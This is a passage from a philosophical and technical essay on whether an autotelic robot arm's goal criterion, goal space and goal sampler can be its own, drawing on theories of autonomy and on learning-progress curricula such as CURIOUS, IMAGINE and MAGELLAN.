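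Endorsement may not be necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a weak-willed person still authorises what she does, even though she acts against her better judgement. It also argues that people can abandon their long-term plans and still govern themselves.

### Responsiveness and the power to revise

The tuned monitor approves the criterion whether or not approval is warranted. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against acting as she does. Others require only that she respond to her own reasoning, meaning that she can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them. A person who reasons well from false beliefs can meet the second requirement but fail the first.

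When the learning-progress criterion leads the arm to give up on the locked drawer, the arm is responding to evidence about a goal, and that evidence never affects the criterion. Suppose morning sunlight improves the camera's view of the left side of the table. The arm's success rate there rises every morning and falls every evening, so the criterion keeps rating those goals highly, although the arm is learning nothing. This is a reason against the criterion itself. An arm that worked this out and amended the formula to discount changes in the light would have a much better claim to its criterion than one that kept choosing goals by the original formula.

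Wheeler's *Autonomy* discusses Margaret Boden's account, which treats this ability as one of three dimensions of autonomy, each a matter of degree. The others are how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, and how far those mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an outside design. The arm does fairly well on experience, since its ratings depend on its own record of practice. It does badly on reflection because it cannot examine or modify the formula that turns the record into ratings.

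Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also arrive at a life-plan of its own and adapt it to experience and evidence, which raises the question of what makes a life-plan its own. He suggests starting with an easier question, whether a machine could add new values and preferences to the set that governs its behaviour. Some researchers propose that brains do this by Bayesian inference, which updates the strength of a prior attitude in light of new evidence, and engineers already use such methods. But someone has to specify what counts as evidence for a value, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

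Suppose an engineer who wants towers lets the arm rewrite its criterion every night by trying small variations in simulation and keeping whichever one leads to taller towers. The arm has good evidence for each revision, but every revision serves an aim that it has never examined. One could require that the arm be able to revise that aim as well, but it would need a standard for doing so, and the same question could arise about that standard, and so on in a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human counterpart, a person whose indoctrination has left her unable to question her own attitudes and who is in effect governed by her "programmers".

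A demanding version of the test also excludes people who seem to govern themselves, though badly. Othello kills Desdemona on terrible evidence, and he may be too jealous to take in evidence of her innocence. He still seems to be the author of his actions, unless one holds that nobody can be if their character has causes beyond their control.

### Being engineered

The tower-building arm seems to fall short because of how it acquired its nightly procedure. This is the idea behind a history test, under which a component is the agent's own only if the agent acquired it in the right way.

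The best-known case for such a test comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, and *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) applies it to machines. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and erase her competing ones. Beth now loves long days at work, and when she reflects critically on her new life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers.

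Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are psychological twins in every relevant respect. If he is right, no test of the agent's present state alone can be complete. Tests for endorsement and for responsiveness to reasoning give the same result for Ann and Beth.

Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible for their actions. Their argument has five steps:

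1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent does not possess an attitude authentically if it is under a compulsion to have it, unless it arranged the compulsion itself. Compulsion requires that the agent be unable to shed the attitude.
3. A robot needs some built-in objective, such as a reward function, before it will do anything at all, including learn.
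4. Designers install this objective, and the robot cannot shed it.
5. So the robot has the objective by compulsion, which undermines its responsibility for whatever it does as a result.

The third step answers the objection that a robot learns most of its attitudes for itself. The arm's interest in balancing blocks may come entirely from its own practice, but the learning-progress formula guided that practice.

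The fourth step is weaker than it looks. An engineer can let a robot arm rewrite its own reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä say only that installed objectives *seem* practically impossible to shed, and they grant that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt those it thinks reasons support best. Such a robot could presumably drop some of the values it started with. Perhaps it could never drop whatever it uses to judge values, but the same may be true of people.

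The argument relies mostly on the comparison with manipulation. Hakli and Mäkelä claim that programming a robot is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to the way people ordinarily acquire their values. But the brainwashers destroyed values Beth had spent years refining, which is plausibly a large part of what they did wrong, and a newly built arm has no earlier values to destroy.

Mele anticipated this objection. He imagined a devil who creates an agent that already has attitudes it cannot shed and identifies with them. The devil does not bypass any agent's control over its mental life, because there was no earlier agent with any such control. Mele still thinks one can reasonably regard these attitudes as compelled, and Hakli and Mäkelä extend that verdict to robots. But the devil's case lacks much of what made Beth's persuasive, so someone could agree with Mele about Beth and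 still think the devil's creature merely had an unusual beginning.

This difference can arise even between two robot arms that have the same criterion. One arm spends six months developing its own way of rating goals, and then an engineer replaces that method overnight with the learning-progress formula. The other arrives from the factory with the formula installed. The first arm is in something like Beth's position, while the second is more like the devil's creature or a newborn baby.

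The comparison with babies is a problem for the argument. Hakli and Mäkelä answer the objection that genes and upbringing form human character just as programming forms a robot's by saying that what matters is the *kind* of cause. But they also say that compulsion, in Mele's sense, need not come from an agent. Evolution gave babies hunger and a need for company, and babies cannot shed these drives, which shape much of what they learn. If the arm is compelled to follow its reward function, it is hard to see why the baby is not compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä could insist on a designer with intentions, but they say that their argument does not depend on one. They describe their aim as diagnosing a common intuition about robots, not settling whether robots can be responsible, and their argument achieves only the diagnosis.

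A related argument does depend on there being a designer. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* argues that agents must have original agency, that anything designed and programmed has only derived agency, and that no machine can therefore be an agent. Its main example is a paranoid survivalist who builds an armed robot to guard his home. The robot learns to recognise his friends, but one day it shoots a substitute postman, and the survivalist is plainly to blame. According to the paper, a robot trained by reward or simulated evolution would still have only derived agency, because that agency would come from whoever gave the rewards or directed the evolution.

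The example is persuasive partly because the robot carries out its maker's aim of shooting strangers. The arm's engineer had no aim concerning the red block and the left edge of the table. But she did choose the criterion, so the argument may still apply to it.

Copying creates a difficulty for any history test. Suppose an arm works out its own criterion over several years, in a way that passes the test, and becomes so attached to it that it can no longer give it up. An engineer then copies the arm's entire memory into a second arm. On Mele's view, the first arm owns the criterion and the second does not, because only the first brought about its own attachment. Yet the second arm has the same memories of working the criterion out and would defend it in the same way. Mele might accept this result, since Beth is also a kind of copy. But unlike Beth, the second arm had nothing taken from it,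 and it is unclear what it could ever do to make the criterion its own.

### Self-maintenance

Another approach bases ownership on the body. The blog post *Autonomy* (2007) summarises a 2005 article by Pim Haselager, who argues that a system can have goals of its own without having freely chosen them, as long as they matter to its success or failure. On his account, a robot owns its goals when they arise as its body and control system continually work to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping quantities such as its energy level within workable limits. A robot that regulates its own energy therefore has a goal of its own, although it is not free to ignore it. People cannot simply ignore hunger either, but their hunger is still their own. This supports the account, because the history test has trouble with such drives.

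Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require more of an agent. It must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction by norms it generates itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in her body but don't follow any norm of hers, so they are not her actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's, but it is the cat's action. A bacterium that uses its metabolism to steer through its chemical surroundings meets all three conditions, because it produces its own membrane, powers its own movements, and moves in ways that help it survive.

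The individuality condition also addresses the problem that observers can move an agent's boundary. If an agent were distinct only because an observer had drawn a line around it, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer to draw a line around her, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues think a living cell stops this regress because it continually rebuilds the boundary between itself and its surroundings. They say robots usually count as agents only because their parts hold together mechanically and someone judges their performance useful or coherent.

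Abel and colleagues, who take their definition of agency largely from this work, hold that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. A biologist could no doubt draw more than one around a cell. But the membrane is a better-grounded boundary than any line drawn around Agent57, because removing the membrane destroys the cell, whereas redrawing the line does not change the program.

The learning-progress criterion fails this test. An arm that runs on mains power will last equally long whether it practises building towers or pushing blocks about. An arm that runs on a battery and learns to stop practising in time to reach its charger has at least one goal that Haselager would probably count as its own. But it still does not build or repair itself, and a flat battery does not end its existence, because it works again as soon as someone charges it.

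Being artificial does not disqualify a component from belonging to the agent. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues do not include being alive. She argues that this kind of account, unlike one based on intentions, can show that systems made up of people and machines are autonomous agents.

The test gives odd results when what maintains the arm differs from what interests it. Suppose an engineer who wants to save on repairs programs the arm to dock whenever its battery falls to 20%. Her rule serves the arm's upkeep, so by this test it has some claim to be the arm's own, while a taste for towers that the arm developed through years of practice has none. Haselager could reply that a rule an engineer added does not arise from the arm's efforts to maintain itself, but that reply makes the rule's history matter again.

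This standard would also exclude many human goals, such as playing chess, because they rarely help anyone stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid that result by allowing norms that sustain a psychological or cultural form of life, and social norms that an individual has internalised. Playing chess could then count as a person's own goal. Building towers might also count as the arm's own goal if its practice ever became a self-sustaining pattern, but we would then need a way to tell such a pattern from an ordinary loop in a program.

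### Retained authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent delegated if someone holds a *mandate* over it and autonomous if no one does. A mandate is a record that authorises the agent to act on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. Where the agent's goals came from and what they do for the agent don't affect the classification. An autonomous agent may have generated its own goals, been built with them, or received them from someone who then gave up all authority over them.

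Ferreira distinguishes this authority from legal ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. A so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent is autonomous if its owner wrote its goals at the start but kept no authority over how it pursues them, even though it remains the owner's property. A system must first qualify as an agent, and a thermostat does not, partly because it does not assess what matters in its situation.

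The ordinary idea of self-government gives this some support. A country can govern itself under a constitution drafted by a departing colonial power, as long as that power can no longer amend it. Ferreira classifies whole agents, but the idea extends easily to components, so a criterion belongs to the arm if nobody else keeps the authority to replace or overrule it. If an engineer writes the learning-progress formula and then gives up that authority, the formula belongs to the arm.

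This makes ownership depend on events that may have nothing to do with the arm. Suppose the engineer is the only person with authority over the arm, and she dies in her sleep while it is stacking blocks. The criterion becomes the arm's own, though nothing in the arm has changed. This is odd if ownership is supposed to show that the arm now governs itself, but it isn't absurd, since a woman can become a widow without anything changing in her.

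Beth's case is a more serious problem. If the dean retires and the brainwashers disband, nobody still has authority over what she pursues, but she keeps the values they gave her. Ending outside authority over an agent's goals therefore does not guarantee that anything in the agent has taken over that authority.

The distinction between a mandate and a power switch may also be hard to maintain. Someone with no mandate who cuts the power whenever the arm starts a tower has a lot of control over which goals it pursues.

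### Six verdicts on one criterion

One example is a mains-powered robot arm whose learning-progress formula runs on its own computer. An engineer wrote the formula. The arm cannot read or alter it and has no monitoring component to review it. The engineer has given up all authority over the arm, and nobody else has any.

| Test | Is the criterion the arm's own? | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
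| Location | Yes, if the boundary encloses the arm's computer | Drawing the boundary more tightly |
| Endorsement | No | Adding a monitor that reviews the formula and approves of it |
| Responsiveness | No | Enabling the arm to amend the formula for good reasons |
| History, as Hakli and Mäkelä apply it | No | Enabling the arm to shed the formula |
| Self-maintenance | No | Making the arm's continued existence depend on what it practises |
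| Retained authority | Yes | Giving someone the authority to overrule the formula |

The six answers differ even though they concern the same few lines of code in the same arm and nobody disputes the facts. Without touching the arm, an observer could reverse the answer on location by redrawing the agent's boundary, and a lawyer might reverse the one on retained authority by changing the legal arrangements. The other answers would change only if someone rebuilt part of the arm or altered what its survival depends on.

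Rebuilding the arm would not satisfy all the tests at once either. If the engineer installed a monitor that approved of the formula, the arm would then endorse its criterion. But by Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, it would also have acquired another attitude that it holds only because she put it there.

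## Whether the agent must author its goal space

Suppose an engineer types forty block positions into the robot arm's memory as its possible goals and leaves the rest to the arm. One could argue from three premises that the arm's goals are still hers. First, whoever defines an agent's goal space determines in advance every goal it can choose. Second, an agent that chooses from a list someone else fixed only carries out that person's design. Third, goals that an agent has only by carrying out someone else's design are not its own. If all three premises are true, the arm can have no goals of its own until it writes its own goal space, however well it learns to choose.

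### Fixing the options and fixing the choice

The first premise fits best when the goal space is a list. Colas and colleagues describe designs in which the agent picks from *N* preset objectives, such as reaching a guitar or reaching a key. Each goal has its own achievement test and is coded as a row of *N* digits, with a 1 in that goal's position and 0s elsewhere. The agent cannot build a new goal from the old ones, because the new goal would have no digit and no test, so the engineer has already considered every goal the agent will ever pursue.

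An engineer who defines goals as sentences determines which goals are possible when she chooses the words and the grammar, but she almost certainly hasn't thought of every goal. Suppose a robot arm accepts any sentence that combines one of 20 verbs, one of 10 colours, one of 50 objects and one of 20 places. That gives 200,000 goals, or 40 billion if the arm can also pursue two in sequence, and the engineer never thought of most of them. Colas and colleagues expect the possible behaviours of autotelic agents to become too numerous for an experimenter to survey, and suggest that this may be the most interesting thing about such agents.

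A designer can consider every item on a list without deciding which one the agent will pick. A diner who orders from a menu isn't carrying out the chef's plan for her dinner. Two arms with the same forty positions but different selection criteria will behave differently, and the difference doesn't come from the list. One can measure how much a list leaves open in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the chosen goal. If all the goals are equally likely, a list of two leaves one bit open, a list of forty about 5.3, and the 200,000 sentences about 17.6. A list of one leaves nothing open, so the second premise is true in that case, because whoever wrote the list picked the goal.

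The second premise probably gets much of its appeal from cases in which the person who wrote the arm's list of goals also wrote the sampler and the criterion. Her design may then settle everything the arm aims at. Letting the arm write its own list would not help much, since her criterion would still determine which goals were selected. The complaint in such cases is about the sampler and the criterion.

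However, a list-maker who knows how someone chooses can steer him by leaving options out. Suppose a host wants her guest to drink tea, and knows that he likes coffee best and tea second best. If she says the coffee has run out, he will choose tea by his own standard and she will still get her way. So the second premise is false of lists in general but true, or close to true, of some of them.

### Three ways for a goal to be unavailable

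An agent may be unable to represent some goals. For example, a robot arm whose goals are all tabletop coordinates cannot aim to throw a block out of the window, and it cannot detect that this goal is missing.

An agent may be able to represent a goal that it cannot attain, as with the locked drawer. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* that freely combining words produces many unfeasible goals, and that an agent must learn not to waste effort on them. Raw images used as goals have a similar problem, because an agent that tries to reproduce an earlier image exactly may try to change the colour of the sky.

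Or other people may keep a goal off the agenda. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this kind of power famous in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They objected to measuring power only by who wins open disputes, because people also exercise power when they prevent a dispute from starting. In one of their examples, a professor privately decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing once he is there. He may fear looking disloyal or expect no one to support him, and someone who counted the votes would find no conflict.

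The social peer in the simulated kitchen studied by Teodorescu and colleagues is an agenda-setter of this sort. Almost any phrase could serve as a goal in the kitchen, even one that names something the agent would first have to make. But the agent practises only goals that the peer has reported, and the peer reports only goals from its own set, which leads up to freezing and boiling water. The agent's list of goals grows with its experience and converges on that set. Teodorescu and colleagues wanted to guide exploration without forcing it, and nobody orders the agent to boil water, but the agent still ends up with the peer's agenda.

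These restrictions can overlap. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never form a grievance or cannot imagine an alternative. In such cases, other people's influence has made some goals hard to represent.

### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that the range of someone's options matters to autonomy, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He imagined a man who falls into a pit and stays there for life, with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagined a woman alone on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so that she never has a chance to think about anything but staying alive. Raz concluded that neither is autonomous, because the man has only trivial choices and the woman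 has only choices about survival. He held that an adequate range must include options of both kinds, with real variety among them.

An adequate range of options is only one of Raz's three conditions for autonomy. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the other two as appropriate mental abilities and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. In a passage quoted in Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz writes that independence "cannot be reduced to any of the others".

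Neither person in Raz's examples has a restricted goal space. The man in the pit can presumably picture himself as a sailor, and the woman could learn chess if the animal left her alone. He lacks attainable goals, and she lacks the time to consider any goal but one. Authoring everything they can imagine would not help either of them. Raz's cases therefore support requiring that a person have goals she can consider and reach, but not that she author her goal space.

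The cases also don't require anyone to be at fault. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that the man fell into the pit through bad luck and concludes that circumstances alone can stop someone from leading his life on his own terms. Friedrich Hayek disagreed, at least about freedom. In a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he says that the range of physical possibilities open to a person has no direct relevance to freedom, which concerns only relations between people. On his view, a climber with one way off a cliff is free, and even a climber stuck in a crevasse is "unfree" only figuratively. The two positions are compatible if Hayek is talking about who rules a person and Raz about how much of her life she can shape, and self-determination seems to involve both.

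An adequate range of options is harder to define for a robot. Raz suggested that a person needs options that let her exercise the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, such as moving around, using the senses and imagining. Wall objects that life in an Old Order Amish community passes this test, although he thinks such a community does not support autonomy. He adds that the options a person needs also depend on her own nature and plans. The arm's nearest equivalent to a drive is its selection criterion, so one might ask whether its goal space gives that criterion a wide enough range of goals to select from.

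Suppose two arms have the same sampler and the same criterion, learning progress, but different goal spaces. One has two goals, to have the red block at the left edge of the table or at the right edge. The other has the 200,000 sentences. After a few days, the two-goal arm succeeds every time at both goals. Its success rates stop changing, so the criterion rates both goals zero and no longer affects which one the sampler picks. The sentence arm will probably still be improving at something, so its criterion still affects what it does.

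The size of the space therefore matters, but the same engineer wrote both spaces. If the sentence arm could delete goals and deleted all but two, it would have authored its own list, but it would soon have as little to choose between as the two-goal arm. Wall discusses John Stuart Mill's example of women who freely entered polygamous marriages, which Mill regarded as a form of slavery. Wall distinguishes *living* autonomously, which means continuing to make one's own decisions, from autonomously *choosing* a life that may contain few further decisions. At best, the arm that deleted its goals has autonomously chosen such a life. Wall allows that people can bind themselves and remain autonomous, as in an equal marriage, if they still have enough options.

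Having more options is not always better. Wall gives the example of the sirens' song, which sailors cannot resist and would be better off not hearing. A similar option for the arm might be a goal on the left side of the table, where changing sunlight makes the arm appear to keep learning.

### When the missing goals make no difference

A defender of the fixed-list argument might say that a choice is not fully the agent's if the agent could not have chosen otherwise. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against a similar principle, that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided.

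In Frankfurt's main example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He will intervene, with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain, only if Jones is about to decide against the action. He might be able to predict the decision from a twitch that has always come before one choice and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet Frankfurt holds that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there. A machine or blind natural forces could take Black's place in the example.

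Frankfurt argues that the lack of alternatives played no role in what Jones did, since everything would have happened the same way without it. He proposes the narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

The same reasoning suggests testing a goal space by restoring the missing goal and checking whether the agent would still have chosen as it did. Suppose an arm would choose throwing 80% of the time, and building towers and pushing blocks 10% each. If the engineer deletes throwing, and the sampler and criterion follow the earlier formula, the other two goals keep their ratio and rise to 50% each. In a hundred attempts, the arm now builds about fifty towers, roughly forty more than it would have built without the deletion. Another arm would choose towers 80% of the time, and pushing and throwing 10% each. Deleting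 throwing raises its towers only to about 89%, so it would have built most of them anyway. The same deletion therefore gives the engineer much more influence over the first arm's goals than over the second's.

Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's example. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* replies that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom", because he could have produced the sign that sets Black in motion. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* agrees with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but argues that such stories should not persuade anyone who already believes the principle. Even if these critics are right, the fixed-list argument gains little. An arm that chose one of forty positions had thirty-nine alternatives. To show that the arm's goals are not its own, the argument would need a stronger principle than the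 traditional one, requiring that an agent also have had alternatives that were not on the list.

Frankfurt's example applies only partly here, because Jones can consider refusing and Black's plan depends on that. An arm with no code for throwing never comes close to choosing to throw, so the example fits a locked drawer better than a goal the arm cannot represent. Frankfurt was also writing about responsibility for a single action. Wall imagines someone who believes she has several options, deliberates, and picks the only one that was really available. He thinks that if she learned this, she would judge that her choice had lacked something. She might be fully responsible for the choice and still have had less control over her life than she thought.

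### Preferences that adapt to the list

The test of restoring the missing goal can also mislead if the restriction has changed the agent. In the fable that gives Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. It forms without the person's awareness, unlike what he called character planning, in which someone recognises what she cannot have and deliberately trains herself to want other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* applies the idea to people whose preferences adjust unconsciously to oppressive conditions, and notes that feminists disagree about whether these people are less autonomous.

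The fox turned against the grapes because he couldn't reach them, so he might still refuse them if someone lowered them. The better test of whether their being out of reach made a difference is whether he would have the same preferences if he had always been able to reach them. An agent's list of possible goals may likewise have shaped its preferences, so its contentment with the list is weak evidence that the list has done no harm.

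The arm that gives up on the locked drawer is a little like the fox, because its criterion rates the drawer at zero once practice stops producing progress. But the criterion itself has not changed. If someone unlocks the drawer and the sampler still proposes it occasionally, the arm will start to make progress and the rating will rise. An arm that learned its *criterion* from experience would be more like the fox. It could come to rate goals by standards it had learned only from attainable goals, and keep using those standards after the drawer was unlocked. But like the fox, it would need to be able to represent the goal it had rejected.

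### A trimmed list and a short-sighted camera

Two robot arms with the same sampler, criterion and list of tabletop goals would behave identically, even if their lists were limited for different reasons. An engineer might have deleted every goal beyond the edge of the table from one arm's list because she wanted towers and knew the arm would otherwise throw blocks. The other arm might never have had codes for those goals because its camera can't see past the edge.

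On Hayek's account, only the trimmed arm's situation could have any bearing on freedom. On Raz's, the two arms have the same range of options, but the trimmed arm may lack independence. Wall thinks people tend to overrate this sort of difference. He imagines a stranger telling a driver that a car parked in a certain spot will probably get damaged. She takes this as a threat, then learns that it was a friendly warning about construction overhead. Wall doubts that her parking options have improved. But he accepts that unjust interference makes a set of options somewhat worse than an equal natural limit would, and more so when it comes from a spouse or an employer than from a stranger. It isn't clear that an arm has relationships that could suffer in this way.

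Somebody also chose the short-sighted arm's camera, perhaps because it was cheap, so authorship does not cleanly separate the two arms. They differ because the trimmed arm's engineer picked its limit for its effect on which goal the arm would choose. This matters in practice while she is still around. If both arms get a better camera and learn codes for what it shows, both acquire goals beyond the table, but the engineer then deletes the trimmed arm's new goals. Like Black, she needs to act only when the arm is about to depart from her plan. If she has left for good, the two arms differ only in their history.

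The timing of a deletion may also matter. Wall describes a man who has built his life around a family farm and then loses it to market pressure. He may no longer have an adequate range of options, even if a newcomer with the same options would. Deleting throwing from the goal space of an arm that has practised it for months is a little like this, but leaving it out of a new arm's goal space is not, because the new arm loses nothing.

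### Agents that extend their own list

Some agents add to the goals they pursue. An early example is IMAGINE, which Colas, Karch, Lair and colleagues presented in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity Driven Exploration* (2020). The agent moves around a simulated playground, and a simulated partner describes in short sentences what it has just achieved. The agent stores these sentences as goals and learns from them to recognize when it has reached each one. Later it makes new goals by swapping words in the sentences. If it has heard "grasp red cat" and "grow red cat", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. So if it has also heard "grasp red chair", it can set itself the goal "grow red chair", even though furniture cannot grow in the playground.

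Other invented goals are more useful. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only if it brings them water. The agent imagined growing plants, a goal nobody had given it, and learned to favour water over food when it practised. But the designers supplied the word-swapping rule, and the partner supplied the vocabulary, so the agent cannot invent a goal that needs a word it has never heard.

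The playing robots of Zhang, Ge and colleagues have a much broader goal generator, a language model whose vocabulary extends far beyond anything the robots have experienced. A robot's own history helps determine which tasks the model proposes, but the designers supplied the prompt and the model, which learned its vocabulary from other people's writing.

Both systems mainly expand the list of goals the agent might pursue. The goal space also includes goals that the agent can represent but has never proposed. IMAGINE's networks could process "grow red chair" before the agent composed the sentence, so composing it changed what the agent could propose but not what it could represent. A new word from the partner does extend the goal space, but the agent did not invent the word.

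No agent could deliberately choose its whole goal space, because it would have to represent the candidates before choosing among them. People also inherit the range of what they can want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody governs herself without influences she did not authorise. If people still govern themselves, self-government cannot require authoring one's own goal space. This does not show that an arm with an inherited space governs itself, or that every restriction on a space is harmless.

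Leaving the goal of improving the selection criterion out of an agent's goal space could be a serious omission, whoever is responsible for it. An arm whose goals are all block positions, for example, cannot aim to have a better criterion. On accounts that tie self-government to questioning one's own motives, the arm resembles someone whose upbringing has left her unable to question what she wants. If the engineer added the missing goal and a way to pursue it, the arm would be better able to govern itself, even though the engineer had written that part of its goal space too.

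## Whether the agent must author its goal sampler

An agent that inherits its goal space might still make its goals its own by how it samples from that space. Designers of autotelic agents often write samplers that follow learning progress, so that the agent mostly practises what it is getting better or worse at. No one tells such an agent what to do next, and its next goal depends on facts about its own abilities that its designer doesn't have. If any kind of sampler can make an agent self-determined, this kind probably can.

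### How a learning-progress curriculum works

The sampler estimates how often the agent has succeeded at each goal in a recent batch of attempts. It subtracts the success rate in the batch before that and ignores the sign of the result, which gives the *absolute* learning progress. It then draws goals in proportion to their absolute progress, except for a fixed share of draws that it makes uniformly at random. With *N* goals and a random share ε, the probability of drawing goal *g* is

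*p*(*g*) = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) · |*LP*(*g*)| / Σ|*LP*|,

where *LP*(*g*) is the change in the success rate on *g*, and Σ|*LP*| is the sum of the absolute changes over all goals.

Suppose the robot arm has four goals and makes 20% of its draws at random.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Absolute progress | Probability of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
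| Stack two blocks | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.583 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.317 |
| Open the locked drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each goal gets 0.05 from the random draws, and touching a block and opening the drawer get nothing more. The changes add up to 0.30, and two-block towers account for two thirds of that, so they also get two thirds of the remaining 0.80.

The probabilities shift as the arm improves. Suppose its success rate at two-block towers rises only from 0.90 to 0.92, while its success rate at three-block towers rises from 0.30 to 0.48. It then draws three-block towers 77% of the time and two-block towers 13%.

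Ignoring the sign of a change in success rate matters when the arm forgets a skill. Suppose practice with towers lowers the success rate for touching a block from 0.95 to 0.80, while the rate for three-block towers rises from 0.85 to 0.90 and nothing else changes. The sampler then picks touching 65% of the time. If it counted only improvements, it would pick touching 5% of the time, and the skill might keep getting worse. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) cites machine-learning results suggesting that a formula without absolute values may explore less well.

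The random draws keep the estimates up to date. They send the arm back to the drawer about once in twenty draws, so the arm would eventually detect the change if someone had unlocked the drawer.

The estimates are also noisy. If each batch contains 20 attempts and the arm succeeds at a goal half the time by luck, the success rates of two successive batches will differ by about 0.125 on average. That is more than the real progress on three-block towers in the table. Larger batches reduce this error, but they make the sampler slower to respond when a skill stops improving.

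### From a few skills to thousands of sentences

Early work on artificial curiosity rewarded agents for surprising observations. As *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* recounts, this led to the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent gets stuck on random noise because it never learns to predict it. Researchers therefore began to reward agents for reducing their errors, which they cannot do with noise. Forestier and colleagues applied the same idea to goals. Their humanoid robot sat in front of two joysticks, one of which moved a second robot that could hit a tennis ball. The humanoid also perceived things it could not affect, including two objects that moved at random, and had to discover for itself which goals it could make progress on.

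*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) applied the formula above to a simulated arm controlled by a neural network. The arm had four achievable kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube somewhere in the air or on the table, and stacking one cube on another. It spent about a tenth of its attempts testing itself, and used the results to decide which kind of goal to practise. It then drew a particular goal of that kind at random. In the run the paper describes in detail, the arm learned to control its gripper first, then to push, and later to place and stack.

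The team then shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. The arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for a version that chose kinds of goal at random. Its advantage over random choice also grew as the team added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. The team sums up its approach as "do whatever you want, but be curious". The arm chose which goals to pursue, using its designers' definition of curiosity.

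CURIOUS keeps a separate record for each kind of goal, which works when there are only a few kinds and someone has sorted the goals into them. When goals are sentences, there may be too many for an agent to try each one even twice. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with an agent that learns to predict its progress. The agent is a small language model acting in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where it can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Whether a goal is possible depends on what is in the scene. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion if there is no water, because it first needs water to grow plants.

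A second copy of the language model estimates the agent's chance of achieving each goal. MAGELLAN trains this copy on the outcomes of recent attempts and stores its earlier versions. It measures progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current version's estimate and an earlier version's. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for others like it. The sampler draws some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training, and draws the rest in proportion to estimated progress.

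In the main experiment there were 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, so a uniform sampler would try one about once in every thousand attempts. Gaven and colleagues compared four samplers over 500,000 attempts each, and repeated every comparison eight times:

- MAGELLAN.
- A uniform sampler.
- A sampler that updated its estimate for a goal only when the agent practised that goal.
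- A sampler that tracked average progress in groups of goals that an expert had sorted in advance.

They also considered testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals, with or without expert groups, but this took too many extra attempts to be practical for training.

MAGELLAN was the only sampler without expert groups that brought the agent to 90% success on every type of possible goal. The sampler with expert groups got there faster, largely because the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to avoid. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of the agent's success rate were off by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 for the sampler that tracked each goal separately, which could only predict failure on new goals.

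Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals at different points in training. When the agent was making progress on growing carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the sampler with expert groups. The estimates gave no guidance when the agent was making no progress on any goal, and the expert groups then helped the agent find a learnable goal sooner.

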